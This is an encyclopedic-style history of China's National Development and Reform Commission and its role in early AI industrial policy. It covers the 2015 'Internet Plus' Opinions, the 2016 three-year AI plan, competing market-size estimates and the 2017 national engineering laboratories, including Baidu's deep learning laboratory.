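# China's National Development and Reform Commission and early AI industrial policy, 2015–2019

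## The planning commission and the "Internet Plus" policy of 2015

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planning ministry. It drafts the country's five-year plans, steers public investment and answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. In July 2015 the State Council issued the "Internet Plus" policy, which aimed to bring internet technology into every sector of the economy. Artificial intelligence (AI) was the last of the policy's eleven fields, and the NDRC was to lead it. Over the next two years the NDRC issued a three-year AI plan with three other agencies and approved national engineering laboratories for AI, one of them under the search company Baidu. In July 2017 a broader national plan gave the coordinating role to the Ministry of Science and Technology, though the NDRC kept money, projects and influence.

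### The commission and its neighbours

The commission began in November 1952 as the State Planning Commission, modeled on Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency. It became the State Development Planning Commission in 1998 and took its present name in 2003. It ranks third among the State Council's ministries, and its remit overlaps with so many of theirs that it is known as a "mini-State Council".

In 2015, the commission wrote plans that other ministries and the provinces had to work from, approved major projects, and directed investment money from the central budget. It could also convene other ministries because it ran the offices of several committees under the premier. It enforced competition law until 2018, and in February 2015 it closed an investigation of the American chip designer Qualcomm with a fine of about 975 million US dollars.

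Three other agencies matter for early AI policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) runs national research programmes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, security and data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for manufacturing, telecoms, electronics and software. Its vice-minister, Huai Jinpeng, told a press briefing in June 2015 that his minister liked to find two ITs in the abbreviation, industrial technology and information technology (State Council transcript, in Chinese, 2015). MOST and MIIT answer to the State Council, as the commission does. The commission could convene the two ministries and draft documents for them, but it was not their superior.

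### From a speech to a State Council document

On 5 March 2015 Premier Li Keqiang announced in the annual government work report that the government would draw up an "Internet Plus" action plan. The reporter Li Haixia's *"Internet Plus" Makes Its First Appearance in the Government Work Report* (2015) called it the brightest spot in that year's text. Accounts differ on who proposed the idea. The State Council's *Premier Li on Internet Plus traditional industries* (2016) says the premier put it forward first, while China Daily's *Internet plus combines traditional industries with internet* (2015) credits Ma Huateng, head of the internet company Tencent, whose industry stood to gain from it.

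The economic reasoning behind Internet Plus was that China had very large internet companies, but the rest of its economy made little use of digital tools, as Goutti and Péquignot (2015) explained to the French Treasury that July in *Plan « Internet Plus »*. Premier Li Keqiang saw an opportunity, suggesting that China might now stand "at the same starting line" as the developed countries with regard to the internet, according to the State Council's *Premier urges use of Internet Plus to boost growth* (2015).

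The commission led the drafting, which began in March. The Chinese transcript of the June briefing lists ten departments in all, including MIIT, the finance ministry and CAC, while USITO's *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan* (2015), a summary from an American IT industry office, lists the commission and ten others. The drafters ran online questionnaires and chose fields that urgently needed to modernise, that the internet could clearly improve, or that the public cared about most. The State Council approved the text on 24 June, dated it 1 July and published it on 4 July as document number 40 of 2015, the *Guiding Opinions* on Internet Plus (the 2015 Opinions below). Opinions of this kind are instructions to ministries and local governments rather than a statute.

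The commission played a large part in writing its own mandate. Its vice-chairman, Lin Nianxiu, presented the document at the briefing and took most of the questions on it. In the State Council's *Policy briefing* (2015), the official English transcript, Lin listed three obstacles: a lack of understanding between traditional and internet firms, industries with high barriers to entry, and weak technical support, including slow and expensive broadband.

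### Eleven fields and who led them

The Opinions have three parts: general aims, eleven fields of action containing forty tasks, and twenty-five supporting measures. The aims are set for 2018 and 2025, without numerical targets. By 2018 the internet was to be a driver of growth and a major channel for public services, with better networks and fewer regulatory obstacles. By 2025 a "networked, intelligent, service-oriented and coordinated" industrial system was to be basically in place.

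A list of responsible agencies follows each field in brackets. The first list includes a rule for reading all the others: "the first listed is the leading department, similar hereafter" (DigiChina, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the "Internet Plus" Plan*, 2015, an English translation with the Chinese text). Under this rule, the eleven fields have the following leading departments.

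| Field | Lead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Entrepreneurship and innovation | NDRC | 3 |
| 2. Collaborative manufacturing | MIIT, jointly with NDRC and MOST | 4 |
| 3. Modern agriculture | Ministry of Agriculture | 4 |
| 4. Smart energy | National Energy Administration | 4 |
| 5. Inclusive finance | People's Bank of China | 3 |
| 6. Public services | NDRC | 5 |
| 7. Logistics | NDRC | 3 |
| 8. E-commerce | NDRC | 4 |
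| 9. Transport | NDRC, jointly with the transport ministry | 3 |
| 10. Green ecology | NDRC | 4 |
| 11. Artificial intelligence | NDRC | 3 |

The commission is listed first among the responsible agencies in seven of the policy's eleven action areas and appears in all of them. Three of the other four areas already had a strong lead agency: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology for manufacturing, the agriculture ministry for farming, and the central bank for finance. The fourth is energy, where the National Energy Administration is listed first but is subordinate to the commission.

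The supporting measures follow the same pattern. The commission is listed first for nine of the twenty-five, including those on networks, open data and market access. MIIT leads the measure on chips, servers and operating systems, CAC the one on security, and MOST the one on open-source software. The most important assignment, leading the use of central budget money for major Internet Plus projects, went to the commission alone. Lin told the briefing that it was already working out a scheme for these projects with other departments.

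### Artificial intelligence, the eleventh field

The entry on AI opens with the general aim of offering AI services to any innovator through internet platforms, speeding up breakthroughs in core technology, and spreading AI through homes, mobile devices, cars and robots. It also calls for "backbone enterprises" that lead AI worldwide, using the Chinese policy term for large firms expected to lead their industry. It names the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and CAC, in that order, as the responsible agencies. This order, read with the rule in the first field, is the only basis in the text for calling the commission the lead department for AI.

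The first of the three tasks was to build up an AI industry. It called for new computing clusters able to support very large-scale deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and for large collections of speech, image, video and map data for training. (The English version has "music" where the Chinese has "speech".) Researchers and companies were to use these resources to develop and commercialise computer vision, speech processing, biometric recognition, natural language understanding, automated decision and control, and new ways for people to interact with machines. The products would go into consumer goods and factories.

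The second task, on smart products, was to pair traditional industries with internet companies. Makers of household goods were to work with them on smart homes. Carmakers were to set up joint innovation platforms with them for driver assistance, sensing in complex surroundings and in-car devices. Security firms were to work with them to develop and sell accurate image recognition. The AI entry describes image recognition as a matter of product quality and service and does not mention limits on its use.

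The third task covered terminals, meaning the devices people hold or wear. China was to enlarge its market for high-end mobile devices, strengthen the technology inside them and find more uses for wearables. The task also included improving robots' sensing, interaction and control.

The first task is notable in hindsight because the cabinet was calling for computing power and training data, which any AI industry needs, as early as mid-2015. But the entry has no budget, deadline of its own or measure of success, and it does not specify who should own the clusters or who could use the data. The agencies listed in brackets had to make those decisions.

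### How the policy travelled

After the State Council issues a document of this sort, ministries write plans for the tasks assigned to them, and provinces and cities write local versions of the document. Where the central budget pays, the ministry in charge issues a call for projects, and companies, institutes or local governments apply.

Ministries and local governments quickly issued their own plans for Internet Plus. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Government (2015) issued its plan on 12 August, six weeks after the date on the Opinions, and listed AI fourth among five leading technologies, after cloud computing, the Internet of Things and big data and before quantum computing. MIIT's action plan (2016), which covered 2015 to 2018, prioritised manufacturing and small businesses. The three-year plan for the tenth field, *Implementation Plan for "Internet Plus" Green Ecology* (2016), gave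 each task an agency and a deadline. The commission, for instance, was to lead work on a database for monitoring natural resources and the environment, with a detailed scheme due in 2016. Although the commission was not listed first for energy, the NDRC's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of "Internet Plus" Smart Energy* (2016) still carried an NDRC document number. The equivalent for AI was the three-year plan of May 2016.

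Agencies also reported back to the State Council. In June 2016, for example, the National Energy Administration reported on its field at a State Council meeting. The agency's chief economist, Li Ye, described the hearing as a check and a push from above, according to the State Council's transcript (2016) of the briefing that followed.

*Research on the Policy System of the "Internet Plus" Action Plan* (2020), published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, found that the policy documents were fragmented, the local plans were much alike, the supporting measures were vague, and there was no mechanism for evaluating progress in stages. The drafters had foreseen at least some of these problems, since the Opinions warned local governments against blind construction and duplicate investment.

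### The joint conference

The Opinions call for the commission to set up and lead an inter-ministerial joint conference, a regular meeting of ministries, to coordinate the policy, settle major questions and push the work forward. An office under the conference would handle the daily work, and a committee of experts from different fields and industries would advise the government. Lin defended the arrangement by saying that experience had shown that such mechanisms make administration more efficient.

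It is unclear who sat on the conference. The Opinions name no members, and no membership list or minutes have come to light. The departments that drafted the document are the obvious candidates, but this is a guess. There is also no public record of the conference taking a decision on AI. The expert committee is just as obscure. By contrast, the 27 members of the AI advisory committee that MOST formed in November 2017 are publicly known. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a biography of each.

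In July 2022 the State Council approved a joint conference on the digital economy with twenty departments, again under the commission, according to the State Council's *Inter-ministerial system established for development of digital economy* (2022). In *Another Major Top-Level Design for the Digital Economy*, the brokerage analysts Lü and Guo (2022) list coordination of "Internet Plus" plans and policies among the conference's duties. This is decent evidence that the commission was still responsible for this coordination seven years later, though it doesn't show that the 2015 conference did much.

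### One field among eleven

AI was a small part of the policy. It accounted for three of the forty tasks and one line in the goals for 2018, under which AI and similar technologies, and the capacity to industrialise them, were to "strengthen clearly". The whole document ran to more than 17,000 Chinese characters and used the phrase "Internet Plus" 61 times, by the count printed with Zhao and Hua (2015), in *"Internet Plus" Top-Level Design Unveiled*. The measure on major projects, the one that came with central budget money, lists mobile internet, cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things as the technologies to back, but not AI. The term also does not appear in the Chinese transcript of the June briefing, where reporters asked about ride-hailing apps and small businesses.

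The 2015 policy listed AI alongside logistics and e-commerce as one more field to which the internet could be added. Internet platforms would supply AI, and internet companies would bring it to carmakers and appliance firms. *Overall Development of the Internet Plus Initiative* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) dates the reversal of this order to the 2019 government work report, which introduced "Intelligence Plus" and gave AI and big data the role of upgrading traditional industry.

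AI was the only technology among the policy's eleven fields. The other ten were existing sectors or activities that could go online. The first task listed under AI dealt with what the technology itself required. Someone in the drafting group evidently thought AI deserved more than a mention under manufacturing.

The commission led on AI as the ministry that ran Internet Plus, just as it led on parcel logistics and waste recycling. Nothing in the Opinions suggests that the State Council had considered MOST as an alternative lead for AI in particular. The listing did give the commission the right to draft policy for AI and to call in MOST, MIIT and CAC to help.

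## The three-year AI plan of May 2016

The commission used that right on 23 May 2016, when it published the "Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan (the 2016 AI plan), drawn up with MOST, MIIT and CAC. The AI entry of the 2015 Opinions lists the same four agencies. The plan's stated purpose is to implement the Opinions, and it cites no other legal basis. CSET published a full English text, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, and describes the plan as "one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry".

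### Goals for 2018

The plan sets all its goals for 2018, so there were about two and a half years left to reach them:

- platforms for basic AI resources and for innovation
- the basics of an industry system, an innovation service system and a standards system
- some breakthroughs in basic core technologies
- technology and industry level with the rest of the world overall, and ahead in some applications and system-level technologies
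- several backbone enterprises that lead the world in key areas, within a "green and safe" industry
- a market for AI applications at the 100-billion level

CSET's English translation uses "locally leading" in the fourth goal, which could suggest a lead within China, but the Chinese text means a lead over other countries in parts of the field.

Only the market goal has a number, and the plan gives neither a currency nor a definition of the market. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) rendered the goal as "more than 100 billion yuan", or about 15 billion US dollars, and the drafters surely meant yuan. *China rolls out three-year program for AI growth* (2016), from the state news agency Xinhua, omitted the figure.

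### Nine projects

The plan has nine "key projects" in three groups, which follow the three AI tasks of the Opinions. Each "project" is a paragraph or so about a field of work, with no named company, site or contract.

The first group of projects deals with the technology itself. One covers core technology: chips, sensors, operating systems, storage and servers, and techniques such as computer vision and machine translation. Companies, universities and institutes were to work on these together, partly in the national engineering laboratories that the commission approved the following year. The project also includes brain-inspired computing, meaning hardware and software modelled on how nervous systems process information.

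The other project in this group aimed to make AI cheaper to develop through shared resources. It called for large collections of training data (documents, speech, images, video, maps and industry data), standard test sets, and shared computing clusters. Unlike the Opinions, the 2016 AI plan specified who could use the data, stating that the collections should be "open to society". It did not settle who would own the clusters or pay to run them.

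The second group applies AI to homes, vehicles, unmanned systems and security. Makers of household goods were to offer smart products to hotels, offices and shopping malls as well as families. Drones and unmanned boats were to carry goods, survey land, inspect power lines and help with rescues. The security project covers surveillance and alarm equipment.

The third group covers terminals, wearables and robots, from translation software on phones to robots for disaster relief, counter-terrorism and riot control. Parts of it have little to do with AI. The wearables project, for example, includes work on flexible displays, denser batteries and fast wireless charging.

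The vehicle project best illustrates the plan's level of technical detail. It repeats what the Opinions had asked of carmakers and internet companies, then names adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and automatic parking. It also covers self-driving cars, which the AI entry in the Opinions had not mentioned. These would need their own chips and operating systems, high-precision maps and positioning, and software for perception, decisions and control. Places "where conditions permit" were to run pilots with cars connected to each other and to cloud services.

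An engineer could have drawn up a list of research topics from this paragraph. But it calls only for self-driving technology to mature gradually, without setting a date or a level of automation, and it does not mention traffic law or liability for crashes. The project on unmanned systems handles regulation better, since it calls for improvements to the airworthiness and safety rules for drones.

### Supporting measures

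The plan includes six measures to support the projects. The funding measure lists the central budget, special construction funds, money for upgrading industry, and national research programmes as sources. No single agency controlled all of these, so funding the plan depended on several agencies agreeing. Private money was to come from angel investors, venture capital, the stock market and corporate bonds.

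The agencies wanted common standards for connecting devices, for cybersecurity and for privacy, along with a way to assess how intelligent an AI system is. They also hoped to promote Chinese standards abroad. The measure on intellectual property encouraged companies to patent key technologies and called for public patent pools. The measure on talent covered university courses, training bases and the recruitment of senior specialists. The measure on international cooperation called for competitive AI companies to expand overseas in step with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment and construction abroad.

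The last measure, on organisation, puts the plan under the Internet Plus joint conference. It also provides for regular contact with experts and key companies, and for an AI industry alliance.

### No budget, no names, no deadlines

The plan contains no overall budget figure, and none of its nine projects has a budget, a responsible agency or a deadline. The organisation measure only requires departments and regions to work out who is responsible for what and to track progress.

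The commission's Internet Plus plan for green ecology, from January 2016, was more exact than the AI plan. It gave each of its 24 tasks an agency and a deadline. The environment ministry and the oceanic administration, for instance, had until the end of 2017 to improve the online monitoring of pollution. Some of the deadlines were soft ("continue year by year"), but the reporting rules were strict. Each lead agency had to put an official of bureau rank in charge, assign the work to named individuals, and send the commission a written report every January.

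One likely reason for the difference is that many of the environmental tasks were ones government agencies do themselves, such as building databases and drafting standards. The AI projects depended mostly on companies, and a ministry can't easily give a carmaker a deadline for a self-driving car. That doesn't explain the missing agencies, though, because somebody in government had to be responsible for the shared training data, and the plan doesn't indicate who.

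### What "safe" and "security" mean

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and in the 2016 AI plan it mostly means cybersecurity. The plan calls for secure network equipment, security services covering cloud, network and device, and better protection of networks in key sectors. It mentions privacy once, in the list of standards to write. It also includes some ordinary product safety, for driving and drones. Its closest reference to the safety of AI systems themselves is a "public service platform" for the security of intelligent systems, which it does not describe.

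A separate word, *anfang*, refers to the security industry, which sells cameras, alarms and access control. The plan's project for this industry aims to increase sales of its products. It promotes video recognition and biometric identification, sensors for crime, fire and natural disasters, and demonstration zones for AI-based public security in some residential communities or cities. The plan also calls for quickly making equipment in important public places smarter, and it sets no limits on any of these measures.

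The plan doesn't discuss risks from AI itself, such as harmful mistakes, unfair treatment of people, job losses or systems escaping their operators' control. It treats AI as a product that needs a bigger market and protection from hackers.

### Two further plans in 2016

The plan called for a special programme on smart hardware, and MIIT and the commission published one within four months, on 21 September 2016. The programme defines smart hardware as internet-connected products that can collect and process information and offer functions such as sensing and interaction. The definition covers smart watches, in-car devices, home medical equipment, service robots and industrial sensors.

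The targets in MIIT's *Special Action for the Innovation and Development of the Smart Hardware Industry* (2016) are much more precise than those of the AI plan. By 2018 China was to have over 30% of the world market and an industry worth more than 500 billion yuan. (USITO's English summary, *Smart Hardware Action Plan Published*, at one point gives 500 billion as the size of the world market, but the Chinese text gives it as the size of China's industry.) Over 10% of the industry's patents were to be overseas patents, and industrial devices were to raise production efficiency by at least 20%. The programme again lists funding channels without amounts. It carries an MIIT document number, so MIIT probably took the lead.

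In November the State Council issued a five-year plan for "strategic emerging industries", sectors the government had picked for special support, such as biotechnology and electric cars. The plan gives AI one of the six sections in its chapter on information technology. It borrows heavily from the May AI plan, including the same eight areas for trials, which range from manufacturing to "social governance". The November plan also adds, among other things, AI for managing cities and a demand that leading companies open their research platforms to outsiders.

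An annex divides the work into 69 tasks. For AI, it still lists the commission first, followed by MOST, MIIT, the finance ministry and CAC, with each to act within its own remit. The annex explicitly names the commission as leader for Internet Plus as a whole, but not for AI. The addition of the finance ministry might have helped with funding, but the AI section contains no spending figure or market target.

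### How the money worked

In December 2016 the commission issued rules for central budget grants to high-tech projects. Applicants had to raise most of the money themselves, and the state would add a grant or subsidise the interest on loans. For Internet Plus pilots, the commission would set two or three grant sizes and choose one based on how well a project did in review. National engineering laboratories would instead get a fixed share of their costs.

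An application went first to a provincial development commission, a central ministry or a large state company, which passed it on to Beijing. Outside experts then questioned the applicants, and the commission posted its choices online for at least five working days before final approval. The rules list cloud computing, the Internet of Things, quantum communication and smart cities among the priorities for Internet Plus pilots, but not AI.

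No grant for an AI project under the plan has come to light for 2016, but one for 2017 went to a project very like a small version of the plan's shared-resources project. Sun (2017) reported in *Liangjiang recognized in national Internet Plus project* that the commission had chosen a platform by CloudWalk, a facial recognition company in Chongqing, as one of that year's four key Internet Plus projects. The planned investment was 120 million yuan, a quarter of it from national funds. CloudWalk was to build a large computing cluster, a store of video, audio, images, 3D models and geographic data, and online services for recognising faces, characters and speech.

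The plan, however, called for resources open to society, while Sun describes a platform designed for "national financial and public securities", which presumably means finance and policing. The founder, Zhou Xi, also expected the work to take three years from early 2017, which would run past the plan's end date. As of January 2018, only the first of three phases was due by the end of that year, according to Liangjiang New Area's *Cloudwalk Technology builds AI big data platform in Liangjiang* (2018), a notice from the development zone where the company is based.

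### Did the market reach 100 billion yuan?

Estimates of the size of China's AI industry depend on what is counted. Zhang Zijun, head of an AI research centre under MIIT, gave the most favourable estimate, putting the "core business" of Chinese AI at close to 100 billion yuan in 2018. *Investment Overinflates China's AI Sector, Computer Vision Above All* (Wang and Liu, 2018) reported the figure without defining "core business".

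Other estimates are far lower. The Internet Society of China, an industry body, put the "market scale" of AI at 33.9 billion yuan in 2018, up 52.8% on the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019). The market research firm iResearch (2019) counted 25.1 billion yuan in revenue from AI applied in the "real economy", in industries such as security, finance, manufacturing and health care, and did not expect this figure to pass 100 billion until 2021. MIIT's own vice-minister, Wang Zhijun, later put the "core AI industry" at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). That is about half of Zhang's figure for a year earlier.

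These figures can't all measure the same thing. The Internet Society's growth rate implies a market of about 22 billion yuan in 2017. Wang and Liu also cite data from another MIIT institute that imply about the same total, with computer vision worth 8 billion yuan that year and making up 37% of the AI market. The market would have had to grow more than fourfold in a year to reach Zhang's figure. Zhang was much more likely counting more kinds of business.

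The labels do little to clarify this. iResearch's forecast for 2019, 57 billion yuan, is described on the same page as both the "core AI industry" and AI's contribution to the real economy. The main question is how much of a product's price to count. For a 300-yuan smart speaker, an analyst could count the whole price or only the speech recognition software. Estimates for 2025 still differed widely. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025) reports that one MIIT institute expected a core AI industry of over 1.2 trillion yuan, while China Daily reported a figure of 4.77 trillion from another institute affiliated with the same ministry.

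The plan's phrase "market application scale" sounds broader than a core industry, and the nine projects include whole appliances, cars and robots. But the agencies can't have meant the full value of all such goods, because four months later two of them set a target for the same year of 500 billion yuan for smart hardware alone. On the narrower counts, China reached between a quarter and a third of the plan's target. Zhang's estimate would put China roughly on target, but it is the outlier, and it came from an official whose parent ministry had helped set the goal.

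## The national engineering laboratories approved in 2017

The 2016 AI plan relied on national engineering laboratories for some of its work on core technology, and the commission approved a batch of them in early 2017. The laboratory program was about ten years old by then, and its early calls had been for laboratories in shipbuilding, high-speed rail and power transmission.

### What a national engineering laboratory was

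The commission started with three pilot laboratories in December 2005, one of them for vacuum metallurgy, and issued general rules in July 2007. In a question-and-answer text on the rules, an official said industry was running short of core technology because China had turned many of its state research institutes into companies. The official also described a gap between basic research and the engineers who might use it. The commission wanted 100 laboratories by 2010 to help close it.

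Under the commission's 2007 rules, a company, a research institute or a university could host a laboratory. The laboratory's work was to build prototypes, test industrial processes, study technical standards, train engineers and provide technical services to the rest of the industry. The host had to raise the money to build and run the laboratory, and had to keep it open to outside users. The commission added a subsidy, and the ministry or provincial commission that had forwarded the application was supposed to add more. Applicants could also ask for the title without state money, but they went through the same review.

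Every laboratory had to report once a year. From time to time the commission also hired outside assessors, who looked at each laboratory's research results, use of equipment, work with universities and support from its host. There were four grades. A laboratory graded excellent or good could get further support, one that barely passed got a warning, and one that failed lost its title.

The similarly named state key laboratories belong to the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). Their rules place them in universities and research institutes, where they do basic and applied basic research. A dedicated central fund contributes to their running costs, equipment and research of their own choosing. The commission's laboratories instead received help with construction and had to cover their own running costs, which suited wealthy companies better than university departments.

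### How the commission chose

On 26 August 2016, three months after the AI plan, the commission issued a call for Internet Plus laboratories. The call included three laboratories and gave deep learning the most weight, according to the AI news site Synced's *China's National Engineering Laboratory of Deep Learning Technology was Established* (2017). The text of the call has not been found. This section uses the commission's February 2016 call for environmental technology as an example because it is available in full and ran under the same 2007 rules.

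The commission decided which laboratories it wanted, and applicants competed to host them. The environmental call lists thirteen laboratories, on subjects from air monitoring to livestock waste. For each one it describes a problem, the technologies to work on and what an applicant must already be able to do. The laboratory for waste incineration, for instance, was to deal with unreliable equipment and secondary pollution, and applicants already had to be able to develop and test incineration technology at an engineering scale.

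The procedure had five steps:

1. The applicant picked one laboratory from the list, since no organisation could apply for two. It found partners among companies, universities and users, and hired a consulting firm with a top-grade licence to write the application.
2. The ministry, province or state company that passed applications on to Beijing checked them. It could forward only one applicant for each laboratory.
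3. The commission had experts review the applications it received.
4. It approved the winner's funding request and gave the laboratory its name.
5. The host built the laboratory, and the body that had forwarded the application inspected the result.

Applicants for the environmental laboratories had until 1 April, less than eight weeks, to apply. The standard application outline covers the state of the technology abroad, the team, the site, the budget and the risks. It also asks for an environmental impact assessment, a requirement presumably written for factories.

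The grant rules of December 2016 set time limits for the later steps: ten working days for a first check, thirty for outside review, fifteen to decide and publish the choice, and five to issue the approval. That adds up to about three months. The Internet Plus call predated these rules, so they may not have governed it. But eight weeks for applications and three months for review, counted from late August, would end in January 2017, when the commission approved at least one of the AI laboratories.

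Under the general conditions, applicants needed a long record of research in the field, experience leading major national projects, advanced facilities and a body of results that could move the industry forward, so newcomers had little chance even if they had good ideas.

### Baidu's laboratory

Baidu announced on 20 February 2017 that the commission had approved it to lead the National Engineering Laboratory of Deep Learning Technology and Application. Marbridge Consulting's *Baidu to Lead Construction of National Deep Learning Technology Lab* (2017) lists four partners: two universities, Tsinghua and Beihang, and two institutes, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The inclusion of the last two suggests that Baidu and the commission took the standards work seriously.

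Four people were to direct the laboratory, according to Synced's *Baidu leads China's Construction of the Upcoming National Engineering Laboratory*, a translation of Baidu's own text. They were Lin Yuanqing, the head of Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning; Xu Wei, a Baidu scientist; and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua and Li Wei of Beihang, both academicians, a title for China's most senior scientists.

The laboratory's seven areas of work were deep learning, computer vision, computer hearing, biometric identification, new ways for people to interact with machines, standardisation services, and intellectual property in deep learning. Baidu wanted it to be "first in China and first-class in the world". Lin wanted systems that already worked in simple settings to handle harder ones, such as speech in a noisy room or a conversation that runs over several turns.

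Baidu promised the laboratory computing power, algorithms and data. Marbridge Consulting noted that in return Baidu could use the laboratory's training programmes and postdoctoral posts to attract staff. This was useful at a time when, according to a Tsinghua computer scientist quoted by Synced, companies hiring the university's students were "easily paying them by the millions".

The deep learning laboratory opened on Baidu's campus on 2 March. Sun Wei, an official from the commission, said it would strengthen China's capacity for innovation and help the country lead the field, according to Beijing Review's *Baidu Sets up Deep Learning Lab* (2017). Robin Li, Baidu's chairman and chief executive, called the laboratory "the national team of deep learning" and hoped it would perform like China's women's volleyball team rather than its footballers. MOST later used the "national team" phrase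 for a group of AI companies.

In 2015, Li had proposed a "China Brain" to the country's top political advisory body. It was to be the world's largest deep learning platform, built with government support and open to developers, entrepreneurs and researchers. The laboratory, with four partner institutions, was much smaller than this, but at the opening Li said he was "very content" with how things had turned out.

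#### A laboratory without a building

Shortly before the laboratory opened, Meng reported in *China's first 'deep learning lab' intensifies challenge to US* that it would have no physical presence and would be a research network based mostly online. This is probably compatible with the account of an opening ceremony on a campus. In the *Yuanqing Lin interview*, published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, Lin described the laboratory as a shared platform on Baidu's machines. Researchers would log in to use software, computing power and large datasets, and good results could go straight into Baidu's products.

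Lin gave the example of reproducing a published experiment. Normally a researcher has to find the code, the data, and a computer powerful enough to run them. The platform would provide all three, and a single command would repeat the experiment. A laboratory like this needs servers and staff, which Baidu had on its campus, but not a building of its own.

#### The public money

The announcements don't include the amount the state paid. Asked directly about government resources in the interview, Lin said only that the government was "definitely going to invest some funding" to build up the infrastructure. The amount can't be calculated from the December 2016 rules either, because the percentage for their fixed share of costs is set in each individual call.

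The subsidy was probably small by Baidu's standards. Synced put the company's research spending over the previous two years at 20 billion yuan. A grant of 30 million yuan, the amount of national funding planned for CloudWalk's computing platform, would have been 0.15% of that.

### What the laboratory produced

Baidu's products already used much of the technology the laboratory was set up to study, and this earlier work cannot be counted as the laboratory's output. The company founded its Institute of Deep Learning in 2013. Yang and Yu list applications developed since July 2012 in *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, covering voice search, image search, advertising, translation and the reading of printed text. Baidu had also let outside developers use some of its speech and face recognition for free. By the time of the approval, it claimed 97% accuracy in speech recognition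 and 99.7% in face recognition.

The same goes for PaddlePaddle, Baidu's software for building and training neural networks. Baidu had released it before the commission approved the laboratory, and chose it as the software for users of the shared platform. It is harder to tell whether later versions came from the laboratory. Baidu's *PaddlePaddle* (2019), a set of slides for developers, describes AI Studio, which came out in July 2018 and offers free computing, ready-made data and online courses. According to the slides, AI Studio had 46,000 developers and more than 3,700 data sets. It is very close to what Lin had described, and the laboratory may well have contributed to it, but Baidu presents it in the slides as part of PaddlePaddle and doesn't credit the laboratory.

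The laboratory is credited with one activity, a training course. Baidu and the laboratory set up "Whampoa College", named after a famous military academy of the 1920s, to train "chief AI architects" for Chinese companies. Students met Baidu's senior engineers and worked on business problems from their own firms. The course fits the laboratory's task of training people, though it also taught other companies to use Baidu's software.

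The slides also list first places in international contests on face detection, video recognition and the control of a simulated prosthetic leg, again crediting Baidu's models rather than the laboratory. The company and the laboratory used the same people, machines and software, so even Baidu's managers might have struggled to separate the research of one from that of the other.

Lin resigned in October 2017, less than eight months after the laboratory opened, to start an AI company. He had taken over from Andrew Ng, Baidu's departing chief scientist, in March, but Baidu removed him in a reshuffle at the end of August, according to Dou (2017) in *Head of Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning Lin Yuanqing Confirms Departure*.

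### Support or recognition

The evidence mostly favours seeing the laboratory as official recognition of a company that was already ahead, rather than as public support for new research. The commission's conditions for applicants all but required the winner to be a leader in the field, and Baidu's spending was far larger than any likely subsidy. Lin thought the money mattered less than the laboratory's standing as a "flagship" that would lead national projects and influence policy. The 2019 slides list the laboratory under the heading "Widely Recognized by the Government and Industry".

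In China Daily's *Baidu to lead national AI effort*, Tan Tieniu, vice-chairman of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, said that American researchers dominated the most fundamental work and that a national laboratory was meant to address this. But the commission had designed its scheme for industrial technology, and fundamental research was the job of MOST's laboratories. Wang Guanchun, who ran a Beijing AI company, said Baidu was well placed to lead because it had already invested so much in the field.

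The commission might have replied that the support was supposed to work by recognising a leader. Under the 2007 rules, laboratories are to make full use of existing facilities, and state money is a small addition meant to draw existing resources to better uses. On that view, the laboratory was worthwhile if the title led Baidu to share what it would otherwise have kept to itself. Baidu may have shared some data and computing time because of it, but the title probably didn't change much, since the company was already giving away PaddlePaddle and access to its speech and face recognition.

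### The other laboratories

According to Baidu's announcement, nineteen laboratories were approved in the round. Baidu was also a partner in two others, for brain-inspired intelligence and for big data system software. If the Internet Plus call, like the environmental one, limited each organisation to one application, Baidu could only have joined additional laboratories as a partner.

There is a stronger case that the brain-inspired laboratory was meant for new research. The commission approved it in January 2017, and the University of Science and Technology of China opened it in Hefei on 13 May. Its partners included Fudan University and an automation institute in Shenyang, according to Xinhua's *China sets up national lab developing brain-like AI technology* (2017). It aimed to develop a new way of computing modelled on the brain, and applications for it. CGTN's *Brain-inspired Intelligence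 Laboratory set up to boost China's AI industry* reported that the university's president, Wan Lijun, headed the laboratory and argued that studying how the brain handles information would help to complete AI technology. The laboratory was also supposed to help create an industry in brain-inspired chips and robots, which, unlike speech recognition, were hardly products yet.

Tsinghua hosted the laboratory for big data system software, the programs that store and process very large collections of data. Tsinghua University (2017) announced the laboratory's founding on 13 September, more than half a year after Baidu's laboratory opened.

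Other laboratories approved in 2017 used AI or data for a particular purpose. Beijing Normal University led one on online learning, with Tsinghua, the phone company China Mobile, the speech technology company iFLYTEK and the firm Elernity. It was meant to address the uneven supply of good teaching materials and the lack of teaching suited to individual pupils. Another laboratory focused on educational data, and Peking University hosted one on big data analysis.

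### After the reorganisation

By August 2020 the commission had written new rules for national engineering research centres, an older type of body that would now take in some of the laboratories. Like the 2007 rules, they allow companies, institutes and universities as hosts and are meant to turn research into usable technology. They also emphasise secure and competitive supply chains, which the 2007 rules don't cover.

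The educational data laboratory is now called the National Engineering Research Center for Educational Big Data and, by the center's own account, joined the new scheme in 2021. Tsinghua's laboratory for big data system software also became a centre, according to the university's list of its government-approved research bodies, which includes entries from as late as 2024. Two older laboratories, for digital television and electronic commerce, are still listed there as national engineering laboratories, so the change did not reach every laboratory, at least on paper.

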